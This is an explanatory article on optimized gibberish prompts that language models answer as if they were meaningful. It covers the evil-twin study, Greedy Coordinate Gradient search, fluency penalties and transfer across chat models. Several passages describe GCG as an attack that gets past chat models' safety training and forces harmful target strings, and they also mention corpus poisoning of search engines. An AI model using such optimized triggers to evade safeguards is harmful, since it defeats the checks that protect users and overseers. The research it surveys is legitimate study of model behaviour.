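# Nonsensical optimized prompts that AI models treat as meaningful

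## What it means for a model to treat gibberish as an instruction

A gibberish prompt is a string of text that a fluent reader can't understand but that affects an AI model much as a clear instruction would. A search algorithm usually assembles the string by trying one fragment of text after another and keeping whatever moves the model's output toward a goal the researcher has set. Most of the known examples work on language models, the programs that write a chatbot's replies. Image generators similarly produce consistent images for certain made-up words.

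In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024) started from the readable prompt "Describe the star formation process." Their algorithm returned "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", which includes three Cyrillic letters, and the language model Vicuna-7B gave similar answers to both prompts. An English speaker can pick out "of stars" and might guess at "production" and "effect", but would hardly know how to respond to the whole prompt. The team also showed the model's answers to GPT-4, a stronger model, and asked what prompt could have produced them. GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?" A person would call this the better paraphrase, but by the team's measure it matched the original prompt less closely than the gibberish did.

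### From text to probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often fragments of words. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, using a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of the Llama models, from which Vicuna derives, has 32,000 tokens. Common words tend to have their own token, while rare words are split into several. The vocabulary also includes punctuation, fragments of computer code and pieces of words from many languages. Gibberish prompts look the way they do because the search that produces them draws on the whole vocabulary and joins tokens without regard to word boundaries.

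The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Training has set these numbers, and tokens that occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar vectors. Many layers of arithmetic combine the vectors to produce one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. To write an answer, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs again.

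The model processes "Bundcules" with the same arithmetic as "describe" and produces a full set of next-token probabilities, with no step that tests whether the input makes sense. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 different 20-token prompts. Nearly all of them are nonsense to a person, and a search has to find only one that works.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one calculated with the prompt and the earlier tokens in view:

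P(answer | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, its probability is their product, 0.04. Answers can be hundreds of tokens long, which makes the product very small, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. In this example, the natural logarithms are −0.69, −0.22 and −2.30, and their sum, −3.22, is the log-probability of the answer.

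Perplexity expresses the same information per token. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability, here 3.22 divided by 3, or 1.07, which gives a perplexity of about 2.9. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity can measure how unlikely a prompt is under the model, or how unlikely an answer is given the prompt. Gibberish prompts have high perplexity, but the answers that follow them have low perplexity.

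### Comparing two prompts

GWU's *Intriguing properties of language models*, the project page of the evil-twins team at George Washington University, describes a prompt as a distribution over possible answers. Two prompts are then alike if they make the same answers likely, whatever they look like on the page. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution P is from another, Q:

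KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × [ln P(x) − ln Q(x)]

The sum runs over all possible outcomes x. Suppose one prompt leads a model to answer "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2, while another gives each answer probability 0.5. The divergence of the second from the first is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), which is 0.376 − 0.183, or about 0.19 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.22 instead. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical.

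A model has too many possible answers to list, so Melamed and colleagues estimate the sum. They sample answers to the readable prompt, compute the log-probability of each answer under both prompts, and average the differences. For the star-formation pair, the divergence was 4.4 nats for the garbled string and 16.3 nats for GPT-4's question. A typical answer to the original prompt is therefore about 80 times less probable under the garbled string and about 12 million times less probable under GPT-4's question. These factors are large because small differences compound over the whole answer. Spread evenly over 100 tokens, 4.4 nats would make each token about 4 percent less probable, and 16.3 nats would make it about 15 percent less probable.

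KL divergence compares the exact wording of answers, so a sensible paraphrase scores badly if it draws an equally correct answer that opens with a different phrase. This probably affects the score of "What leads to the creation of new stars?" The garbled string's low score therefore shows that it closely reproduces the model's behaviour, but not that it expresses the request better. Because KL divergence is calculated only from outputs, it also doesn't show how the model produced them.

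### Four kinds of strange input

Research on gibberish prompts is closely related to research on several other kinds of odd input, and findings about one kind are easy to misapply to another.

**Random strings** are tokens that nobody has tuned to produce a particular reply. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) report that Llama 2 and Vicuna chat models typically refuse a completely random string, saying that the question does not make sense. Newer models also tend to recognise that such strings are meaningless. To find rare, extreme responses, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, sampled short strings of mixed scripts and symbols and fed them to ten open-weight models and two commercial ones. In the responses they print, the model often recognises the string as unreadable, sometimes states that it should ask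 for clarification, and then keeps writing anyway. In one response, Qwen3.5-9B drafted a polite request for clarification, labelled it final, and kept redrafting it until it reached the length limit.

How often nonsense strings trigger runaway replies depends heavily on the model. With strings from one common source, Qwen3-14B ran past 20,000 tokens on about 0.4 percent of them and Phi-4-reasoning on every one tested. GPT-5.4 did so on about 1.3 percent. In these cases the model fails to stop, but the strings contain no hidden request for it to fulfil, and a runaway reply is poor evidence that the model found meaning in them.

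Gibberish found by search can look just like a random string, and a model's own perplexity does not distinguish the two. Cherepanova and Zou found that the average negative log-probability per token under Llama 2 7B was 11.7 for optimized gibberish, 11.6 for random tokens and 4.1 for natural prompts. Guessing evenly among all 32,000 tokens would score 10.4, so Llama predicted both kinds of nonsense worse than that. The two do differ on a cruder statistic. Each token is slightly easier to predict from the one before it in optimized prompts than in random ones, though still much harder than in natural text.

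The searched strings are distinctive mainly because they produce a specific reply, such as an account of how stars form or a sentence chosen in advance. Most of the studies discussed here find these strings with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that improves a prompt by swapping one token at a time.

**Readable text that is irrelevant to the task** is easy to understand, but it is unclear why it would help a model. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write instructions about tone, ritual or persona, and discarded any that contained words connected with the task, such as "number", "proof" and "calculate" for mathematics problems. Placed ahead of the questions, the remaining instructions often did as well as standard prompting methods, and sometimes better. The paper contrasts these meaningful sentences with the cryptic text that many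 adversarial methods produce.

Invented words in grammatical sentences go back to Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) reports a model turning "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". People can do part of this. The paper borrows an old example from the schoolmaster Andrew Ingraham, "The gostak distims the doshes". An English speaker can tell that doshes are countable things and that a gostak can distim them, but not what a dosh is.

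Models can recover much more meaning from nonsense when they have a whole passage. Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, took 150 passages and replaced the content words with nonsense, keeping the word endings, the punctuation and small words such as "the" and "into". They told GPT-5.1 what they had done and asked for a translation into normal English. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the translations averaged 0.59 against the originals and 0.43 against unrelated passages of the same genre. Memorization may explain some of the similarity, since the best score, 0.99, went to an excerpt from *Great Expectations*. But unpublished student essays, which the model cannot have seen, averaged 0.61. Only reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, did the task well. Translations were closer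 to the original when a passage had a larger share of small grammatical words, which fits the idea that those words provide the clues.

This is not proof that models can interpret gibberish in general, because the two kinds of text differ in origin. A person wrote the passage about federal law or Dutch bacon before anyone disguised it, and the disguise left its grammar intact. An algorithm produced "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect" by keeping the tokens that raised a score, so the string may have no meaning to recover.

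### Where the finding came from

Researchers documented the phenomenon before chatbots were common. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short phrases that would mislead a model whatever text followed them. The search was guided by gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of favourable film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 percent, even though the search excluded words that express an opinion. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used a variant of the method to find prompts that improve a model's accuracy. The model RoBERTa, judging reviews by filling in a blank, got 85.2 percent right with the hand-written lead-in "this movie was" and 91.4 percent with "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone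 totally". Practical interest in such prompts faded as models became better at following plain instructions, but researchers kept studying them, partly because similar strings can get past a model's safety training.

### Responding and reading

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, cite the star-formation pair as a sign that researchers still don't understand something fundamental about how language models process language. The evidence repeatedly raises the question of whether a model has read a string just because it responds as if it understood it.

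On one view, a model treats gibberish as an instruction if it produces the answer that a reader of the request would produce, and requiring more means requiring it to get there as a human would. The opposing view is that the search has found a combination of inputs that happens to trigger the right output, much as a bent wire may open a lock without being a copy of the key. Both views predict similar outputs, but they differ on what should happen when someone changes the string. If the model reads the string, related tokens should be interchangeable, and the answer should shift in step with the change. If the string merely triggers the output, it should fail after small alterations or on another model, for reasons that have little to do with meaning. A given prompt may work partly in both ways, as the visible "stars" in the garbled string suggests.

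## How search algorithms arrive at unreadable prompts

The search that produced the string about star formation only compares numbers, and how it compares them explains much of the string's odd appearance.

Every search of this kind tries to lower a number called the loss. If the goal is one particular answer, the loss is the negative log-probability of that answer:

L(prompt) = −ln P(answer | prompt)

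A loss of 6.0 corresponds to a probability of about 0.25 percent, and a loss of 1.1 to about 33 percent. An evil twin is a gibberish prompt that matches the effect of a natural one. The search for an evil twin adds up the loss over many sampled answers.

### Why ordinary gradient descent does not apply

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each adjustable number slightly in the direction that the gradient indicates will lower the loss. This only works for values that can change by small amounts, and tokens can't because they are discrete. For example, there is no token one percent of the way from "lamp" to "capital".

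One workaround is to adjust the vectors that the model would normally look up for tokens, instead of choosing the tokens themselves. The resulting "soft prompt" can work very well but generally matches no text. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier evidence that replacing each tuned vector with the nearest real token's vector badly damages performance.

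Testing every possible prompt is feasible only when prompts are very short. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) notes that finding the best one-token prompt takes one run of the model per vocabulary entry. It builds longer prompts the same way, one token at a time. For prompts of up to three tokens, this method generally beats more sophisticated searches. Each added token multiplies the number of possible prompts by the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, there are about 10^47 ten-token prompts, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 10^30 years to try them all.

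### Greedy Coordinate Gradient, step by step

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, uses the gradient only as a source of suggestions. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced it as a way to get past the safety training of chat models, but it works for any loss with a gradient. The algorithm starts from a prompt of fixed length, which can be arbitrary, and repeats five steps:

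1. Run the model on the current prompt and compute the gradient of the loss at every position.
2. For each position, shortlist the *k* tokens that the gradient predicts would lower the loss most.
3. Build a batch of candidate prompts. Each one differs from the current prompt by a single token, with the position chosen at random and the replacement drawn at random from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every candidate and measure its true loss.
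5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again.

The first step depends on a way of writing tokens as numbers. A "one-hot" vector has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the current token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the model's table of token vectors gives the same result as looking the token up. But multiplication, unlike looking something up, has a gradient, so the calculation yields a figure for every entry, including the tokens that are not in the prompt. The predicted effect of replacing token a with token b is the difference between their two figures:

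predicted change in loss = ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, one forward and one backward pass through the model give 500,000 such predictions. They are accurate only for tiny changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change, so the fourth step measures the true losses.

A toy case shows the difference. All of its numbers are invented. Suppose the target answer is "Paris", the starting prompt is "lamp ; tree", and its loss is 6.0. The algorithm shortlists two tokens for each of the three positions and samples four of the six possible swaps:

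| Candidate | Loss the gradient predicts | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| capital ; tree | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| lamp France tree | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| lamp ; city | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| lamp ; = | 5.6 | 4.2 |

The gradient favours "France", but the equals sign gives the lowest measured loss, perhaps because the model has seen many lists in which an answer follows one. The algorithm keeps "lamp ; =" and computes new gradients. In the second round, "lamp France =" has the lowest loss, 1.9. In the third, "capital France =" has a loss of 1.3 and "ville France =" has a loss of 1.1, so the algorithm keeps "ville". The probability of "Paris" has now risen from 0.25 percent to 33 percent. A person would have stopped at "capital France =", which is easier to read and nearly as good, but the algorithm compares only the losses.

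Real shortlists are unreliable too. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) studied a related search, for passages that a document search engine will rank highly. The gradient identified the best replacement only 9 percent of the time and came within the top ten 58 percent of the time. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) found that helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over the shortlist. The highest-ranked tokens accounted for more than their share of the total improvement, so the gradient occasionally finds a very good swap. But it also ranked many useful tokens too low, mostly punctuation and formatting.

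### Where the algorithm came from

Editing text with one-hot gradients goes back to *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which attacked a program that read news stories one character at a time and sorted them by topic. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto's hundredth birthday moved it from "World", with 57 percent confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95 percent. HotFlip relied on the gradient's estimate of the best change instead of running the classifier on every possible edit. AutoPrompt (Shin and colleagues) applied the idea to whole tokens and added the check on true losses, but it considered replacements for only one position in each round.

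GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in drawing its candidates from all positions at once. This made a large difference when the GCG paper compared the two methods, with the same number of candidates per round, on making a model produce each of 100 harmful strings exactly. GCG succeeded on 88 percent of the strings with Vicuna-7B and 57 percent with Llama-2-7B-Chat, while AutoPrompt succeeded on 25 and 3 percent. A method called PEZ, which adjusts continuous vectors and rounds them to real tokens as it goes, failed on every string with both models. *Corpus Poisoning* describes one likely reason for the gap between GCG and AutoPrompt. A search that picks a single position can spend a round on a place where no replacement helps, and may then pick the same place again.

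GCG is still in use. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reproduces the 2023 algorithm unchanged.

### How little of the space a search covers

Rakotonirina and colleagues searched for ten-token prompts that would make a model write a given continuation. In each round, they shortlisted 256 tokens for each position and tested 256 candidate prompts. They ran at most 50 rounds, so each search tested no more than 12,800 of about 10^47 possible prompts. Two other teams searched for 20-token prompts and tested 256,000 candidates per search. The GCG paper used 500 rounds of 512 candidates, and Cherepanova and Zou used 1,000 rounds of 256.

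Even with a gradient to guide it, a search this small could hardly succeed if only a handful of prompts worked, so there must be a great many. Some searches still fail. Rakotonirina and colleagues discarded every run that did not reproduce the continuation exactly, and they report that fewer than ten tokens were usually not enough. Because their study includes only the successful gibberish prompts, it provides little evidence of how often a given text has a gibberish equivalent.

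The outcome of a single run also depends on chance. Cardoso and colleagues used GCG to search for text that strongly activates a chosen feature in Gemma 2 2B, where a feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to respond to one kind of content. When they ran the search several times from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the highest value that ordinary text produced. GCG changes one token at a time, so it can get stuck at a prompt that no single swap improves, even if changing two or three tokens together would help.

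### Search without gradients

*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) takes a quite different approach, using reinforcement learning to train a small network to write the prompts. The researchers froze the weights of distilGPT-2, a compact language model, and inserted one small trainable layer. This combined network, called the policy, writes a prompt token by token. The researchers attach the finished prompt to a task example, run a second model on it and turn the output into a reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the small layer to make tokens that led to high rewards more likely. After training, they take the policy's most probable token at each step as the final prompt.

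For classification, Deng and colleagues set the reward by subtracting the highest probability of any wrong label from the probability of the correct one, then multiplying the difference by a large factor when it is positive. If the reward were just the probability of the correct label, the policy could learn a prompt that pushes every input toward the same label.

This method needs only the outputs of the model that receives the prompt, so it works even with commercial models whose gradients are private. Its results still tend to be ungrammatical gibberish, so GCG's noisy shortlists can't be the basic reason that optimized prompts are unreadable, though they may add some strange tokens.

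### Why the results are unreadable

*Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) explains that search produces unreadable prompts because fluent language takes up a small part of the space of possible prompts and nothing in the loss favours it. Cherepanova and Zou measured 4.1 nats per token for natural prompts, which corresponds to about e^41, or 6 × 10^17, typical ten-token prompts. Llama's vocabulary allows about 10^45 prompts of that length, so by this rough estimate, about one in 10^27 reads like natural text.

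The rarity of readable prompts would not matter if they always had the lowest loss and the search could reach them. In many searches for a prompt that produces one specific answer, they don't have the lowest loss, because some gibberish makes the answer more probable than any natural question does. In the evil-twin searches of Melamed and colleagues, no prompt can match the original better than the original itself, yet the search almost never recovered it. From an arbitrary start, the twin of "When were atomic weapons first used?" included the Spanish "Cuando" ("when"), a distorted "nuclear" and the beginning of the Russian word for "used". Each fragment presumably lowered the loss when the algorithm added it. Reaching the English question would mean replacing several tokens together, and the mixtures in between may well have a higher loss.

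The starting point therefore matters a great deal. In a warm start, the search begins from a readable guess. Melamed and colleagues used GPT-4's guesses at the original prompts for this purpose, and compared the results on 100 prompts with Vicuna-7B:

| Method | Closer match than GPT-4's guess | Closer match than plain warm start |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's guess | – | 8.5% |
| Arbitrary start | 54% | 10% |
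| Warm start | 92% | – |
| Warm start with fluency penalty | 81% | 30% |
| Warm start with reduced vocabulary | 94% | 56% |

Most warm starts also turned into gibberish. One exception was a prompt asking about the phrase "I see not the waves but the hand of God". GPT-4's guess was already close, at 1.2 nats, and the search returned it essentially unchanged.

### Rewarding fluency

The last two rows of the table show attempts to make the prompts more readable. The fluency penalty adds a term to the loss based on the probability the model assigns to the prompt. It made the match worse than a plain warm start on most prompts, but still beat GPT-4's guess on 81 percent. The prompts contained fewer strange tokens, though few people would call them readable. The penalized twin of the atomic-weapons question was "createdhöokercussionгда when atomic weapons född used".

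That twin was also a much closer match than the one from the plain warm start, at 0.7 nats against 4.4. But the two searches started from different GPT-4 guesses, one at 6.3 nats and the other at 28.3. Comparisons on single prompts are therefore unreliable, and the pattern over all 100 is much better evidence.

The formula that Melamed and colleagues print for the penalized loss appears to have a sign error:

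L = −(1/n) Σ ln P(answerᵢ | prompt) + γ ln P(prompt)

The search minimizes this loss, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a readable prompt has a log-probability of −40 and a gibberish one −110. With γ at 0.05, the value the team used, the last term lowers the readable prompt's loss by 2.0 and the gibberish prompt's by 5.5, so the formula as printed favours gibberish. But in the paper's text and results, a larger γ leads to more natural prompts. The term should be −γ ln P(prompt), with the minus sign used in the work by Shi and colleagues that the team followed. The experiments probably used the correct sign.

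To reduce the vocabulary, the team ran Llama's tokenizer over a collection of English text and barred every token that never appeared, about 15,000 of the 32,000. This removed the Cyrillic letters and other special characters but had no statistically significant effect on the match, so foreign scripts are not essential to how the prompts work. The output was still gibberish, now made of English fragments. One twin ends in "first use ob atomic weaponsandal aws".

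Making prompts more fluent can sometimes make them more effective. Shi and colleagues searched for prompts that help GPT-2 sort reviews and news stories, using a method that adds random noise to continuous vectors and rounds them to real tokens. A light fluency penalty raised average accuracy on all three of their tasks, from 75.3 to 86.4 percent on Amazon reviews and by one or two points on the others. On film reviews, the nearly readable "Kubrick, "The Shining" reached 87.5 percent, while a gibberish prompt with a perplexity above a million reached 87.6. The evil-twin result probably differs because the goal is different. A prompt for sorting reviews only has to make the model favor the right one of two words, and many prompts can do that. An evil twin has to reproduce the probabilities of whole answers, so giving up even a few tokens to fluency does more harm.

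Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty could steer GCG away from dead ends in gibberish. Heavier penalties instead led to weaker activations. Three raters also judged how easily they could recognise the feature's pattern in the resulting prompts, and the penalty made no significant difference to their ratings. The pattern was easier to recognise in prompts that activated the feature more strongly. The team's algorithm, ADAPT, builds its starting prompts from tokens the model considers likely and applies most of its fluency penalty late in the search. It found stronger prompts than GCG for 70 percent of the features, and the raters rated them clearer.

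### BayesPrompt

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that gibberish results from asking an incomplete question. A standard search looks for the prompt that makes the answer most probable. They ask instead which prompt probably came before the answer. By Bayes' rule, that depends on two things:

P(question | answer) ∝ P(answer | question) × P(question)

The second factor, the prior, is the probability that someone would write the question at all, which is tiny for gibberish. Taking negative logarithms turns the right-hand side into the ordinary loss plus a fluency penalty, with the correct sign and a weight of 1. The main novelty is the search method. The team draws samples from this distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method in statistics, instead of looking for the single best prompt.

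The team first fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, to answer short factual questions. They trained a second copy on the same text in reverse order, so that it could start from an answer and write a question backwards. One of these questions serves as the starting point. At each step the algorithm proposes a small edit: a replacement 60 percent of the time, and an insertion or a deletion 20 percent of the time each. New tokens come from a language model's own predictions, so they usually suit the words on one side of them. The algorithm then accepts the edit with probability

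min(1, [π(new) × Q(old | new)] / [π(old) × Q(new | old)])

Here π is the product of the two factors in Bayes' rule, and Q is the chance of proposing one version from the other. If an edit halves π and the reverse edit is equally likely to be proposed, the algorithm accepts it half the time. Accepting some edits that lower π helps the algorithm move on from prompts that no single edit would improve. In practice, it accepted only about 2 percent of proposed edits once the process had settled.

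The team tested the method on 371 questions and had a language model pick the most plausible question for each answer from four candidates. BayesPrompt won 329 times, PEZ 23 times, plain GCG 13 times and GCG with the prior added to its loss 6 times. The same model also gave most of BayesPrompt's questions grammar scores of 0.9 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while scores for the other methods clustered around 0.4 to 0.5.

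These counts overstate the advantage of sampling, since BayesPrompt started from a fluent question and its three rivals from random tokens. Given the same warm start, GCG with the prior came close to BayesPrompt in fluency and the probability of the answer. The six wins from a random start also suggest that leaving out the prior isn't the only cause of gibberish, since that version of GCG had the prior in its loss and still produced strings such as "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel". To produce readable prompts, a search apparently needs both an objective that favors readable text and a way to reach it.

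Readability made the prompts modestly less effective. BayesPrompt's questions made the target answers slightly less probable than the real questions did, while plain GCG's gibberish often made them far more probable. Fluent questions could also differ in meaning from the real ones. For "who is the youngest formula 1 world champion", the method produced "what is the most racing drivers worldwide today", and the answer listed beside it is Lewis Hamilton, not Sebastian Vettel. The experiments used one small model and answers of a few words, so they don't show how much effectiveness readable prompts would lose with longer answers. The evil-twin searches, which used longer answers, lost more effectiveness when their prompts were made readable.

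## Gibberish that reproduces the effect of a natural prompt

An evil twin is a gibberish prompt that imitates a readable one. The readable prompt can lead to many different answers, and the twin is meant to make each of them about as likely as the original does. This is harder than finding a prompt that produces one fixed answer, where the search can stop once the model gives that answer. Melamed and colleagues presented the method in November 2024 at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. Their experiments suggest that a prompt often doesn't have to make sense to people for a model to respond to it as people want.

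### From sampled answers to a loss

Write p* for the readable prompt, p for a candidate twin and d₁ to dₙ for the answers that Melamed and colleagues sample from p*. Their estimate of the KL divergence is then:

estimated KL = (1/n) Σ ln P(dᵢ | p*) − (1/n) Σ ln P(dᵢ | p)

The sum that contains p* is the same for every candidate. Leaving it out shifts all the scores by the same amount and doesn't affect which candidate scores lowest. Dropping the factor 1/n is equally harmless, and what remains is the loss:

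L(p) = −Σ ln P(dᵢ | p)

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the prompt with the lowest loss also maximizes P(d₁ | p) × … × P(dₙ | p). This prompt is called a maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the one under which the sampled answers are most probable. The loss contains only the sampled answers, so the search never uses the text of the original prompt.

The two measures agree in a made-up example. A prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and ten samples contain A six times, B three times and C once.

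| Prompt | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Loss | Estimated KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 8.98 | 0 |
| Candidate X | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 9.38 | 0.04 |
| Candidate Y | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 12.62 | 0.36 |

Subtracting 8.98 from each loss and dividing by ten gives the estimated divergence. Candidate Y makes the most common answer very likely but still scores worse, because it makes B only one-sixth as likely as the original does.

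The average covers only answers to the original prompt, so the score alone doesn't establish that Vicuna usually responds to the garbled star-formation prompt by writing about stars. That prompt's divergence is 4.4 nats. A string that had exactly the original's effect one time in 80, and made the model write something unrelated the rest of the time, would get the same score, because every original answer would be 80 times less probable and ln 80 is about 4.4. Checking what Vicuna usually writes requires reading its replies, which the team did only in its experiments on transfer.

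Melamed and colleagues chose KL divergence partly because Pinsker's inequality turns it into a limit on total variation, the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two prompts give to any set of answers:

total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

Total variation can't exceed 1, so the limit is only informative when the divergence is below 2 nats. At 4.4 nats, the limit is 1.48. One of the closest twins, a garbled request for a data model of a driver on a car-sharing platform, has a divergence of 1.6 nats, and its limit is still 0.89. For most twins, the similarity is an experimental result and the mathematical guarantee is very weak, although the paper's abstract states that twins "provably elicit similar behavior".

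### The contest with GPT-4

The team picked 100 instructions at random from Alpaca, a public dataset for training chat models, and had Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to each. They then ran the GCG search on each set of answers. GPT-4 suggested five short prompts for the same answers, and one of these, picked at random, served as its competing guess.

The prompt with the lower divergence won, and ties counted half for each side. Twins from a warm start beat GPT-4's guess on 92 percent of the instructions, and twins from arbitrary tokens beat it on 54 percent. The higher rate is expected, because a warm start begins with GPT-4's guess and then lowers the same divergence that decides the contest. The 54 percent rate is arguably more surprising, because a search from arbitrary tokens doesn't have the advantage of starting from that guess. With 100 instructions, this rate is statistically indistinguishable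 from a coin flip, so the gibberish did about as well as a fluent guess from a much stronger model.

The full list of prompts suggests that a search from an arbitrary start finds strings that convey a request's topic much better than its details. The search did well when the topic was nearly enough to predict the answer, reaching 3.7 nats for a one-sentence definition of artificial intelligence and 3.8 for how the color blue relates to nature. It did much worse when the answer depended on exact wording or numbers, reaching 36.8 for the meaning of a quoted sentence, 38.4 for a puzzle about days of the week and 55.7 for a problem about how much of a wall Heidi can paint in 9 minutes if the whole wall takes her 45. The gibberish for the painting problem includes "frak", "½" and "Helen", but neither 45 nor 9.

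Melamed and colleagues repeated the warm-start search on Phi-2, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma 2B, with 100 requests about computer code for each model, and reported improvements similar to those for Vicuna.

### What the search corrected

GPT-4's guesses were sometimes poor. For the instruction "Suggest an interesting book to read", it guessed "Can you suggest an inspiring book for starting up a business?", which scored 27.4 nats. The search started from that sentence and produced a string that scored 2.5 nats. The string contained "suggest an interesting", "book" and "recomminds", and no longer mentioned business.

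Other twins also recovered words from the original prompt. For the instruction "Give 5 examples of common family values", GPT-4 guessed a request for "examples of widely accepted family values", at 9.0 nats, while the twin was "letzten bott Five examples ofecommon family valuesily", at 2.2 nats. For a request to design a product that helps people manage their time, GPT-4 guessed a question about an app that uses machine learning. The twin mentions "a time management product" and includes the Russian word for "people".

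The loss never contained the original instructions, so the search must have found "Five", "common" and "product" because these words made the sampled answers more probable. This is good evidence that at least some tokens in a twin work through their ordinary meaning. It also weakens the headline comparison, because some of the 92 percent comes from correcting a request that GPT-4 had got wrong, which is a lesser achievement than beating an accurate paraphrase.

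Accurate paraphrases have a different problem, since KL divergence rewards a prompt for reproducing the wording of the answers. GPT-4's guesses happen to include several that differ only slightly from the original:

| Original instruction | Readable version | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Painting problem, asking "what fractional part of the wall" | Same problem, asking "how much of the wall" | 20.5 |
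| "What is the most efficient way of sharing data between two computers?" | Same question with "to share" | 9.3 |
| "Compare and contrast active listening and regular listening." | "Explain the difference between active listening and regular listening" | 5.1 |
| "How does Newton's Second Law of Motion apply to a rocking chair?" | "Describe Newton's Second Law of Motion." | 2.8 |

Changing "of sharing" to "to share" makes a typical answer about 11,000 times less probable, though hardly anyone would notice a difference in meaning. Removing the rocking chair changes the question completely, yet has less effect than any other edit. Vicuna's answers to the rocking-chair question may consist mostly of a statement of the law, which would explain the low score. Scores for different instructions aren't strictly comparable, because small differences accumulate over long answers. Even so, the table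 shows that divergence doesn't rank prompts by how well they preserve a request.

In the star-formation pair, the gibberish scored 4.4 nats (±0.2) and GPT-4's question scored 16.3 (±0.7). The gap is large compared with the margins of error, but 16.3 nats is an unremarkable score for a sensible paraphrase. The comparison therefore supports a narrower but still striking conclusion, that a string people can't read can steer Vicuna toward particular phrasings more precisely than an ordinary question on the same subject.

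### Fresh answers or old ones

A search that tries many thousands of strings against the same 100 answers tends to pick one that suits those answers partly by luck. A fair test would score the chosen string on new answers to the original prompt. Melamed and colleagues don't specify which answers produced the reported scores for the gibberish prompts. They describe a separate set of 100 answers only for an experiment with soft prompts, in which the tuned vectors came closer to the original prompt when they were tuned on more answers.

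If the evaluation reused the answers from the search, the twins' scores look somewhat better than they should, while GPT-4's do not, since nobody tuned its guesses against the loss. A rough calculation suggests that the effect is modest. Assume that the printed margins are standard errors and that the search chose the luckiest of 100,000 equally good strings. The chosen string's score would then be too low by a little over four margins, or about 1 nat for the star-formation twin. This is far smaller than a gap of 12 nats, but it could change the winner in close contests, and the 54 percent result depends on many of those.

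### Transfer to other models

If a twin exploited some quirk of Vicuna's weights, it should fail on models with different weights. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 warm-start twins directly to 14 chat models, including Vicuna itself, and had GPT-4 judge the replies. A reply received 3 if it faithfully answered the original prompt, 2 if it had the general idea and 1 if it didn't answer the prompt at all. The ratings for ten of the models were:

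| Model | Rated 3 | Rated 2 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 8 | 17 |
| Vicuna-7B (used in the search) | 71 | 22 | 7 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 71 | 24 | 5 |
| mistral-small | 67 | 12 | 21 |
| Llama2-7b-chat | 64 | 28 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 63 | 6 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 7 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 8 | 38 |
| mistral-tiny | 53 | 22 | 24 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 5 | 59 |

The other four models gave between 53 and 64 top-rated replies.

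Vicuna's own row largely makes up for the KL divergence being one-sided, because it shows that the twins usually lead Vicuna to answer the original request. The twins earned 71 top ratings on Vicuna, the model they were made for, and the other 29 replies were wrong or only partly right. Vicuna's result is the proper baseline for the other models. Compared with it, GPT-4's 62 top ratings are a small drop, and Gemini Pro did better than Vicuna.

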